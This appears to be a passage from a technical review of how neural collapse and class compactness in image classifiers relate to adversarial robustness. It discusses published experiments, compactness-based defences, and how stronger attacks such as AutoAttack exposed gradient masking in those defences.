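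Relative spread also falls as training continues. Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image datasets, and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. During this phase, the last-layer activations of each class gathered more tightly around their class average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equally long and spread out to the widest equal angles possible, which for ten classes is 96.4° between any two. The final layer's weights lined up with these averages, and the networks came to pick the class whose average was nearest to the image's last-layer activations. Papyan and colleagues called the combination of these changes neural collapse.

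The tight clusters consist of training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 does not collapse in the same way on test images, and that in several settings more collapse in training was associated with worse performance on new data. Collapse does not always happen in training either. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, found substantial variation within classes on ImageNet. Papyan and colleagues had also used ImageNet, but with only 600 training images per class and without randomly altering the images during training, which probably made the data easier to memorise.

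The result also depends on the measure used. *Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) reports that in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the usual collapse measure fell from 21.3 to 0.034 in the last hidden layer, while the within-class variability of correlations between units rose about sixtyfold.

### What an attack does to the clusters

Papyan and colleagues listed adversarial robustness as one of the benefits of collapse. At successive points in training, they attacked 100 test images per network with DeepFool, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's predicted label. The length of this perturbation relative to the length of the image increased as collapse progressed, and most of the increase came after the networks had stopped making errors on the training set.

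This is the best evidence that lower relative spread goes with more robustness, but it compares each network only with earlier versions of itself, and other things change over the same period. For example, Lyu and Li proved that the normalised margin rises late in training, which is one alternative explanation. The gains were very uneven. Across the 21 combinations of network and dataset, the median rise was 0.025 and the mean was 0.245, so a few combinations account for most of the average.

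Collapse could plausibly improve robustness somewhat. If ten class averages have length R and the angles described above, any two are 1.49R apart, and the boundary between them is 0.75R from each. No arrangement of ten equally long averages puts the closest pair further apart, so changing a label takes a fairly large disturbance of the last-layer activations. But an attacker changes the image, and collapse doesn't limit how far a small change to the image can move those activations.

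Su and colleagues measured how far adversarial attacks move a network's activations from their class clusters. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-11 networks for 400 passes through the data, well past perfect training accuracy, and attacked the training images with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly affected the clusters, but after the attack, the activations of CIFAR-10 images, grouped by true label, were neither tightly clustered nor regularly arranged. Tests on CIFAR-100 and on ten ImageNet classes gave the same result.

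When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the label the network now gave them, each group's average pointed in nearly the same direction as the ordinary average for that label. They called this "cluster leaping". This result is not obvious, since the attack only raised the loss for the correct label, without targeting another class.

The uneven distribution of wrong labels complicates the comparison, so Su and colleagues also ran a targeted attack that pushed the images in each class into the next class on the list. It succeeded on every image. The averages of the attacked groups again had nearly equal angles between them and pointed in directions close to those of the target classes. However, their lengths varied, and the attacked images were more scattered around them than ordinary images are around their own class averages.

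Relative displacement becomes very large in such a network. If the activations of two cat images are typically 0.1R apart and the attack moves one of them 1.49R to the truck average, the relative displacement is about 15. If further training halves the distance between cats, the relative displacement doubles to 30, although the attack is no stronger and the network is no easier to fool. A large relative displacement can therefore come from tight clusters or from a sensitive network.

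### What robust training changes

Su and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have looser clusters than ordinary networks, which suggests that tight clusters are not the source of robustness. The adversarially trained networks do collapse, and the unaltered and perturbed training images form the same arrangement of class averages. The perturbed images stay in their own clusters, so a nearest-average classifier built on the last layer is also robust to perturbations made for the network. However, the perturbed images are more spread out than the unaltered ones, and relative spread falls more slowly from layer to layer than in an ordinary network. On test images, both robust training methods in the study left even less collapse than ordinary training did.

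The other robust method was TRADES, which minimises

loss(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x̄)).

Here x̄ is a perturbed copy of x, and KL measures how much the network's predicted probabilities differ between the two. Minimizing the first term trains the network to label the original image correctly, and minimizing the second trains it to give the perturbed copy the same prediction. Su and colleagues trained networks with β = 6 until both terms were close to zero, and neural collapse did not appear. Relative spread was about ten times that of an adversarially trained network on both original and perturbed images. They concluded that collapse is not necessary for robust classification.

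Across these three training methods, the least robust networks have the tightest clusters of ordinary images. The comparison is small, with only two architectures, and the training method changes many things besides spread, but the result still counts heavily against the idea that a network is vulnerable because its classes are widely spread. Whether perturbed images stay near their own class average is a better predictor of robustness. However, a collapsed network picks the class with the nearest average, so for such a network this is almost the same as measuring accuracy under attack.

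Su and colleagues also measured the relative spread of the attacked images at each layer of the ordinary networks. It matched that of unaltered images in early layers and differed in later ones. A classifier that chose the nearest class average at an early layer labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, in both the training and test sets. The corresponding classifiers in adversarially trained networks scored lower, but the figures are not directly comparable because each network faced perturbations made for it. The 40% is also not a robust accuracy, because the attacker targeted the network's final label. Sabour and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who targets an intermediate layer can change its activations too.

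### Robust and vulnerable classes in the same network

Different networks can have different internal scales, which makes distances hard to compare between them. Comparing classes at the same layer of one network avoids much of this problem, even with plain distances, because the classes share a scale.

Jamroż and Kurdziel (2023) made this comparison in *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, using ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. For each class, they fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the images' activation vectors and used it to calculate how densely the vectors were packed. At the two deepest of the four depths they examined, the classes split into two groups with very different densities.

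The dense classes did not have a smaller average same-class distance. Their distributions were much less bell-shaped, and Jamroż and Kurdziel concluded that each dense class consists of several tight clumps with space between them. Average distance alone can't distinguish such clumps from an even spread. If half of a class sits at one point and the other half at a point 10 away, two random members are on average 5 apart, the same as if the class were spread evenly over a line of length 15.

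Jamroż and Kurdziel compared robustness using randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. The method also gives a certified radius. With high probability, no perturbation smaller than this radius can change the label. They sorted the images into 50 bins by density and, for each bin, trained a smoothed classifier on all the other images. In both architectures and on both datasets, the certified radius dropped abruptly where the bins passed from the spread-out classes to the clumped ones.

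The less robust classes were the ones with tight clumps, and average same-class distance did not separate the two groups. Jamroż and Kurdziel suggest that a small perturbation can push an image out of its clump. These classes may instead be harder to classify, since they contained more images that a network gets right only if it has trained on them, and the smoothed classifiers were tested on images they had not trained on. The two groups did not appear in a convolutional network without a ResNet's shortcut connections, so the pattern may be specific to ResNets.

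Zhu and colleagues found the opposite relation for ordinary errors. In ImageNet classifiers, classes with lower accuracy had more variable last-layer activations. A ResNet-50 classified every test image correctly in its best class but only 16% in its worst. These errors were on unaltered photographs, however, and a class that is easy to recognise can still be easy to attack.

The distance between classes may also help to predict which wrong label an attack produces. Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, used the linear explanation to argue that FGSM should push an input into a neighbouring class. The best of their four distance measures counts the steps needed to reach the other class by moving from one nearest neighbour to the next. They used these distances to pick the four most likely wrong labels for each network.

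| Network and dataset | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% |
| Simpler convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 64.8% |
| Small network, MNIST | 55.3% |

If the wrong labels were spread evenly over all ten classes, any four classes would account for 40% of them, so the MNIST result is only modestly better than chance. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger, but a wrong label is much easier to guess in four tries when an attack sends most images to the same few classes. Su and colleagues found that the wrong labels were very uneven when they attacked CIFAR-10 networks with PGD.

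A more basic problem with using this study as evidence about internal spread is that the paper defines its distances between the network's inputs, grouped by the label the network gives them, rather than between hidden activations. Pan and colleagues also predicted where an attacked image ends up, not how large a perturbation it takes to get there.

### Why tight clusters leave room for attacks

Relative spread describes where a network places ordinary images, and a small example shows how little this restricts the network elsewhere. Suppose an image has just two pixel values. The first is between 0.2 and 0.4 for cats and between 0.6 and 0.8 for trucks. The second is 0.5 in every photograph. A network computes

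s = (x₁ − 0.5) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)

and then, with two ReLU units,

h = max(0, 5s + 0.5) − max(0, 5s − 0.5).

The activation h is 0 when s is below −0.1, 1 when s is above 0.1, and rises linearly in between. Every cat has h = 0 and every truck has h = 1, so the relative spread is zero. But in a small example of cluster leaping, raising the second pixel value by 0.02 adds 0.4 to s and moves every cat to h = 1, where the trucks are.

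A second network uses s = x₁ − 0.5 and is otherwise identical. It gives every photograph the same activation as the first network, so it has the same relative spread. If the boundary is at h = 0.5, an attacker must change x₁ by at least 0.1 to make the second network mislabel even the cat closest to the boundary. In the first network, changing both pixel values by 0.015 is enough for every cat. Two networks can therefore have the same activations on every ordinary image, whatever their relative spread, and still differ greatly in robustness.

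Training on photographs does not favor the second network, because the second pixel value never varies and the loss is the same for both networks. Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilts along the same kind of unused direction. The example also shows that a flat response around the real images can make the tilt undetectable by any measurement on those images.

As an input changes from a photograph of a cat to one of a truck, the activations must move from one class average to the other. Under collapse, they hardly vary among the photographs of one class, so nearly all of the change happens between the classes, where there are no training images. Relative spread does not measure whether this change happens halfway across or right beside the cat photographs. Adversarial training adds training points around each photograph, which pushes the change further away, even if it leaves the clusters a little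 looser.

### How much of the input space a class takes up

The gaps between photographs are part of a much larger region that training leaves unconstrained, which includes images that resemble no photograph. Salvatore and colleagues studied this region by sampling inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until the network's confidence passed that threshold, then repeated this from up to a million starting points.

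They then estimated the dimension of the resulting set with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions. If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 50. The estimate of about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is a participation ratio. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500, but it tends to be far too low when the true dimension is high.

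Salvatore and colleagues connected dimension with vulnerability using a simple model in which the set is an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions. The directions in which it does not extend contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance between the ellipsoid and a random image. This contribution is 509 for d = 20, about the figure for photographs, and 2 for d = 3,060. For comparison, shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a squared distance of about 3. A further term depends on the ellipsoid's size, so a high dimension alone does not guarantee that the set is close.

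The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 across classes, and its samples looked like static. In the most robust networks, the dimension averaged about 250. One with 71% robust accuracy had ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some of its samples were recognisable animals. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

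An ordinary network packs the activations from its training photographs into the tightest clusters, yet the inputs it confidently assigns to each class vary in almost every possible direction. Robust training reduces that variety but leaves the clusters looser. CLIP, which learns to match images with text, has the same problem as ordinary classifiers. For the prompt "a photo of a bedroom", the matching inputs had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528. A string of random letters gave a similar result.

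Every sample started as random noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below the full 3,072 because the sample is finite. The measured 3,060 is therefore almost what we would get if the adjustment had changed nothing. It shows that a very small change turns almost any noise image into a confident "cat", but not that the cats fill nearly the whole space.

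The sampling method also affects the comparison between networks. In a robust network, the procedure has to change the noise much more before it reaches 90% confidence, and large changes in similar directions leave the samples less varied. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed that the distance from the noise to the set grows as the dimension falls, and present this as a second successful prediction. But with this sampling method, dimension and distance partly measure the same thing, and distance to a wrong class is close to a definition of robustness. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the dimension, so it is also unknown whether lowering it directly would make a network harder to fool.

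## Training networks to keep each class compact

If widely spread classes make a network easy to fool, training it to keep each class compact should make it more robust. Several teams have built defences on this idea. Each defence is also an experiment, because the team changes the spread on purpose instead of comparing networks that happen to differ in spread.

### Learned prototypes

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because networks place different classes close together in activation space. They gave each class a prototype, a point in that space which the network learns along with its weights. For an image with activation vector f and correct class y, their loss is

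‖f − w_y‖₂ − (1/(k − 1)) × the sum over all other classes j of (‖f − w_j‖₂ + ‖w_y − w_j‖₂),

where w_j is the prototype of class j and k is the number of classes. The first term pulls the image towards its own prototype. The sum pushes it away from the other prototypes and pushes the prototypes apart.

Suppose an image is 1 away from its own prototype, and the other prototypes are 10 away from both. The loss is 1 − 20 = −19. Multiplying every distance by 10 lowers the loss to −190 but doesn't change which prototype is nearest. Training can therefore lower the loss by increasing the scale as well as by reducing the relative spread.

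Mustafa and colleagues applied this loss at three depths of a 110-layer ResNet, alongside cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, a ten-step PGD attack with a max-norm limit of 0.03 cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.01%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 13.6% with the loss at the last hidden layer alone, 20.7% with it at two layers, and 27.2% with it at all three. Adding adversarial training with PGD examples raised accuracy to 46.7%.

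Other losses that act on distances gave similar results. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, tried a triplet loss, which requires an image to be closer by some margin to a member of its own class than to a member of another class. On CIFAR-10 it reached 25.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 27.2% for the prototypes.

### Centres fixed in advance

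Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) made a different argument in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*. Learning a robust classifier seems to take more examples than learning an ordinary one, and cross-entropy can leave the activations of a class thinly scattered. They reasoned that if training packed these activations densely, each image would have enough neighbours for the network to learn robustly from the existing data.

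Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is

½‖z − μ_y‖₂²,

where z is the activation vector just before classification and μ_y is the centre of the correct class. Pang and colleagues chose the centres before training and never moved them. For CIFAR-10 they used ten vectors of length 10 at the widest possible equal angles, the arrangement that neural collapse also produces. Any two centres are then 14.9 apart. Since the centres cannot move, the network cannot lower this loss by inflating its scale. It has to bring each class closer to its centre. At test time it picks the class with the nearest centre.

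A 32-layer ResNet trained with Pang and colleagues' loss had 24.8% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 3.6% after ordinary training. Accuracy was 18.4% when the class centres were placed at random. With adversarial training, accuracy under the same attack was 55.0% using their loss and 53.9% using cross-entropy.

### What stronger attacks found

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and tested it on published defences. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.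 Of the 49 networks without a random component, 48 were less robust than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 for the two compactness defences and for standard adversarial training.

| Network | Adversarial training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Reported under attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
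| Mustafa and colleagues, ResNet-110 | Probably not | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Pang and colleagues, ResNet-110 | No | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Pang and colleagues, ResNet-32 | Yes | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Madry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | Yes, with no compactness loss | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Croce and Hein do not say which version of the prototype defence they tested. The results Mustafa and colleagues published with their code include a version without adversarial training that scored 89.55% on unaltered images and 31.10% under PGD. These figures are close to those in the table, so Croce and Hein probably tested that version. The 46.7% for the adversarially trained version comes only from the original ten-step attack.

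An independent attack on the fixed-centre defence had much the same result. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines defences using adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for one particular defence. Against a network trained with fixed centres but without adversarial examples, the attack searched for a perturbation that minimised

‖z − μ_i‖₂²

for each wrong class i in turn. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell from 24% to under 0.5%.

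The paper criticises Pang and colleagues for not running an adaptive attack, but they did run one, with almost the same objective as the paper's own. Their PGD attack moved the activations either away from the centre of the correct class or towards the centre of one chosen wrong class. One difference is that the later attack tried every wrong class, so it could succeed on an image that resists a push towards "truck" but not one towards "ship".

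These networks did have compact classes. *On Adaptive Attacks* reports that the fixed-centre network's highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. If a class's score is minus the squared distance to its centre, an image exactly at its own centre would score 0 for the correct class and −222 for the rest. The images were therefore close to their centres compared with the distances between centres. An image at its centre must move at least 7.5 before another centre is nearer, and perturbations of 8/255 could move essentially every test image that far.

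Compactness on clean images is therefore not enough for robustness at this budget, though it may help a little against smaller perturbations. Pang and colleagues also ran an attack that searches for the shortest successful perturbation. Its average Euclidean length was 0.07 with cross-entropy training, 0.17 with fixed centres, and 0.68 with adversarial training using cross-entropy. The 0.17 may be too high, because an attack that works poorly on a network also overestimates the length required.

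### How a compact network misleads an attack

A compact network's gradients can be a poor guide to the nearest adversarial examples, which misleads attacks that rely on gradients. The nonlinear defences that failed had the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls this gradient masking. Compactness losses can cause it in at least two ways.

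The first is through the scores. Write z_i for the score of class i and p_i for its softmax probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + the sum over all other classes i of p_i∇ₓz_i.

If the correct class scores 0 and the others −200, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot be that small, so the computer stores zero and rounds p_y to exactly 1. Every term in the gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks failed for a similar reason, though the rounding happened inside their hidden units.

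Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

−(z_y − the highest wrong score) / (the highest score − the third-highest score).

With scores of 0, −200 and −220, the new loss is −200/220, or −0.91. Dividing all the scores by 100 gives the same value, and the gradient does not vanish. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss that targets the wrong classes one at a time. On the fixed-centre network without adversarial training, AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left 89.48% accuracy, and the attack with the new loss left 0.00%. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 57.07% and 43.50%, so the original evaluation had overestimated that network's robustness too.

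Vanishing probabilities were only part of the problem. When *On Adaptive Attacks* divided the scores by a large constant, accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. The attack had to aim directly at the centres to bring accuracy close to zero.

The second way is through flatness, because a loss that gathers a whole class at one point encourages the network to give nearly the same activations for every image in that class. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient is exactly zero for most cats, although a tiny change makes the network classify them as trucks. An attack that follows the gradient in small steps therefore doesn't move, but one that takes large or random steps can land where the gradient is not zero.

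This may be part of what happened with the prototype defence. Croce and Hein attacked it with 100 steps of ordinary PGD using cross-entropy. Steps of a tenth of the budget left 17.04% accuracy, and steps of twice the budget, which can cross the whole permitted range in one step, left 4.39%. On Madry and colleagues' network, the same two step sizes left 44.93% and 46.46%, so the attack was slightly weaker with large steps. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences make the loss unsuitable for following gradients, and that PGD with very large steps succeeds because it acts as an "informed random search".

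Mustafa and colleagues had looked for gradient masking and reported three signs against it. PGD lowered accuracy more than one-step FGSM, attacks on the network itself lowered it more than attacks transferred from another network, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. They also attacked the combined loss, including the prototypes, which lowered accuracy under PGD only from 27.2% to 27.09%. These results were all compatible with a true robust accuracy near zero. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, still left accuracy at 33.91%, so a gradient-free attack alone would not have exposed the problem.

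Comparisons between versions of these defences are therefore hard to interpret. When Mustafa and colleagues applied their loss at three layers instead of one, accuracy under ten-step PGD doubled, but the extra layers may only have made the network harder to attack with ten small steps. The same doubt applies to the advantage of evenly spaced centres over random ones.

### Newer compactness defences

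Later defences also rely on the geometry of clean activations. *3D-ANC* (2025) uses the evenly spaced class centres of neural collapse to protect classifiers of 3D point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. *CCAR* (2026) instead has each class mainly use its own block of activations. According to the paper, the gaps between blocks, where activations are close to zero, absorb adversarial perturbations.

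This claim needs a test under strong attack, because units that are barely active on ordinary images may become active on perturbed ones. In the earlier example with units A and B, the attacker succeeded by activating such a unit.

A third recent paper, *CÆNL* (2026), trains networks with a loss based on neural collapse to choose which images people should label next. Citing Su and colleagues, it treats robustness as a separate empirical question rather than a consequence of compact activations on clean images.

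### Keeping perturbed images close as well

The losses above, used without adversarial training, place no limit on how far a perturbation can move an image's activations. Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, added such a limit. They started from the observation that an image and its adversarial copy drift apart in the higher layers of a network, and penalised that drift at one layer near the end. Their local compactness term is the average of

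‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

over images x and their perturbed copies x′, where f gives the activation vector at that layer. It is the numerator of relative displacement, averaged over the training set.

Bui and colleagues worried that this term alone might let the activations of different images spread out across the space, so they added a global term, the average over pairs of images of

w_ij ‖f(x_i) − f(x_j)‖,

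where w_ij is 1 if the two images belong to the same class and about −0.01 if they do not. This is the compactness of the earlier defences. The full loss also trains the network to classify original and perturbed images correctly, and to make confident predictions that change little under perturbation.

They added these terms to both PGD adversarial training and TRADES and reported higher accuracy than with either method alone, on unaltered images and under attack. For CIFAR-10, they used a 20-step PGD attack. This provides weaker evidence of robustness than AutoAttack would, particularly because the confidence term pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, where cross-entropy gradients become small.

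Suppose training succeeds, so that the later layers give the same label to every activation vector within a distance r of f(x), and no perturbation within the budget moves f(x) by more than r. Then no perturbation within the budget can change the label. This follows from the definitions for any network, so saying that a network is robust because it meets both conditions comes close to saying that it is robust because attacks fail.

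Mustafa and colleagues stated that a margin of more than 2λ between classes rules out adversarial examples, where λ is the furthest that an attack can move an image's activations. Their loss was designed to widen the margin, but it had no term to keep λ small.

A network can be robust without meeting the two conditions, because its activations may move a long way in directions that do not affect the output of the later layers. Local compactness is one way to be robust, and training can aim for it directly. But training can only penalise the perturbations it finds, and a stronger attack may find others that move the activations further.

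### What compactness adds to adversarial training

To find out whether a compactness term adds anything to adversarial training, researchers would have to adversarially train the same network design with and without the term, then attack both versions with AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues trained such a pair, and the network with fixed centres did 1.1 percentage points better under PGD. AutoAttack then lowered that network's figure by 11.5 points, but Croce and Hein's results do not include the matching network trained with cross-entropy. Their result for Madry and colleagues' network cannot replace the missing one, because that network has a different and larger design.

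A 2019 method by Mao and colleagues, which adds a triplet loss to adversarial training, allows a closer comparison. Their network and Madry and colleagues' network both use the WideResNet-34-10 design. Under AutoAttack, Mao and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 47.41%, and Madry and colleagues' had 44.04%. The difference of 3.4 points is in the direction we would expect if compactness helped. But the two teams trained their networks separately, and other variants of adversarial training on the same design scored anywhere from 34.22% to 53.08%.

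The 53.08% is the result for TRADES, tested at a budget of 0.031. TRADES does not train the network to keep each class compact, and in Su and colleagues' experiments on other network designs, it produced much looser clusters than adversarial training did. If the same is true of this network, the most robust of these WideResNets has loose clusters.

Later improvements have come at least partly from more training data. Two of the leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, with robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%, used an additional 50 million synthetic images in training.
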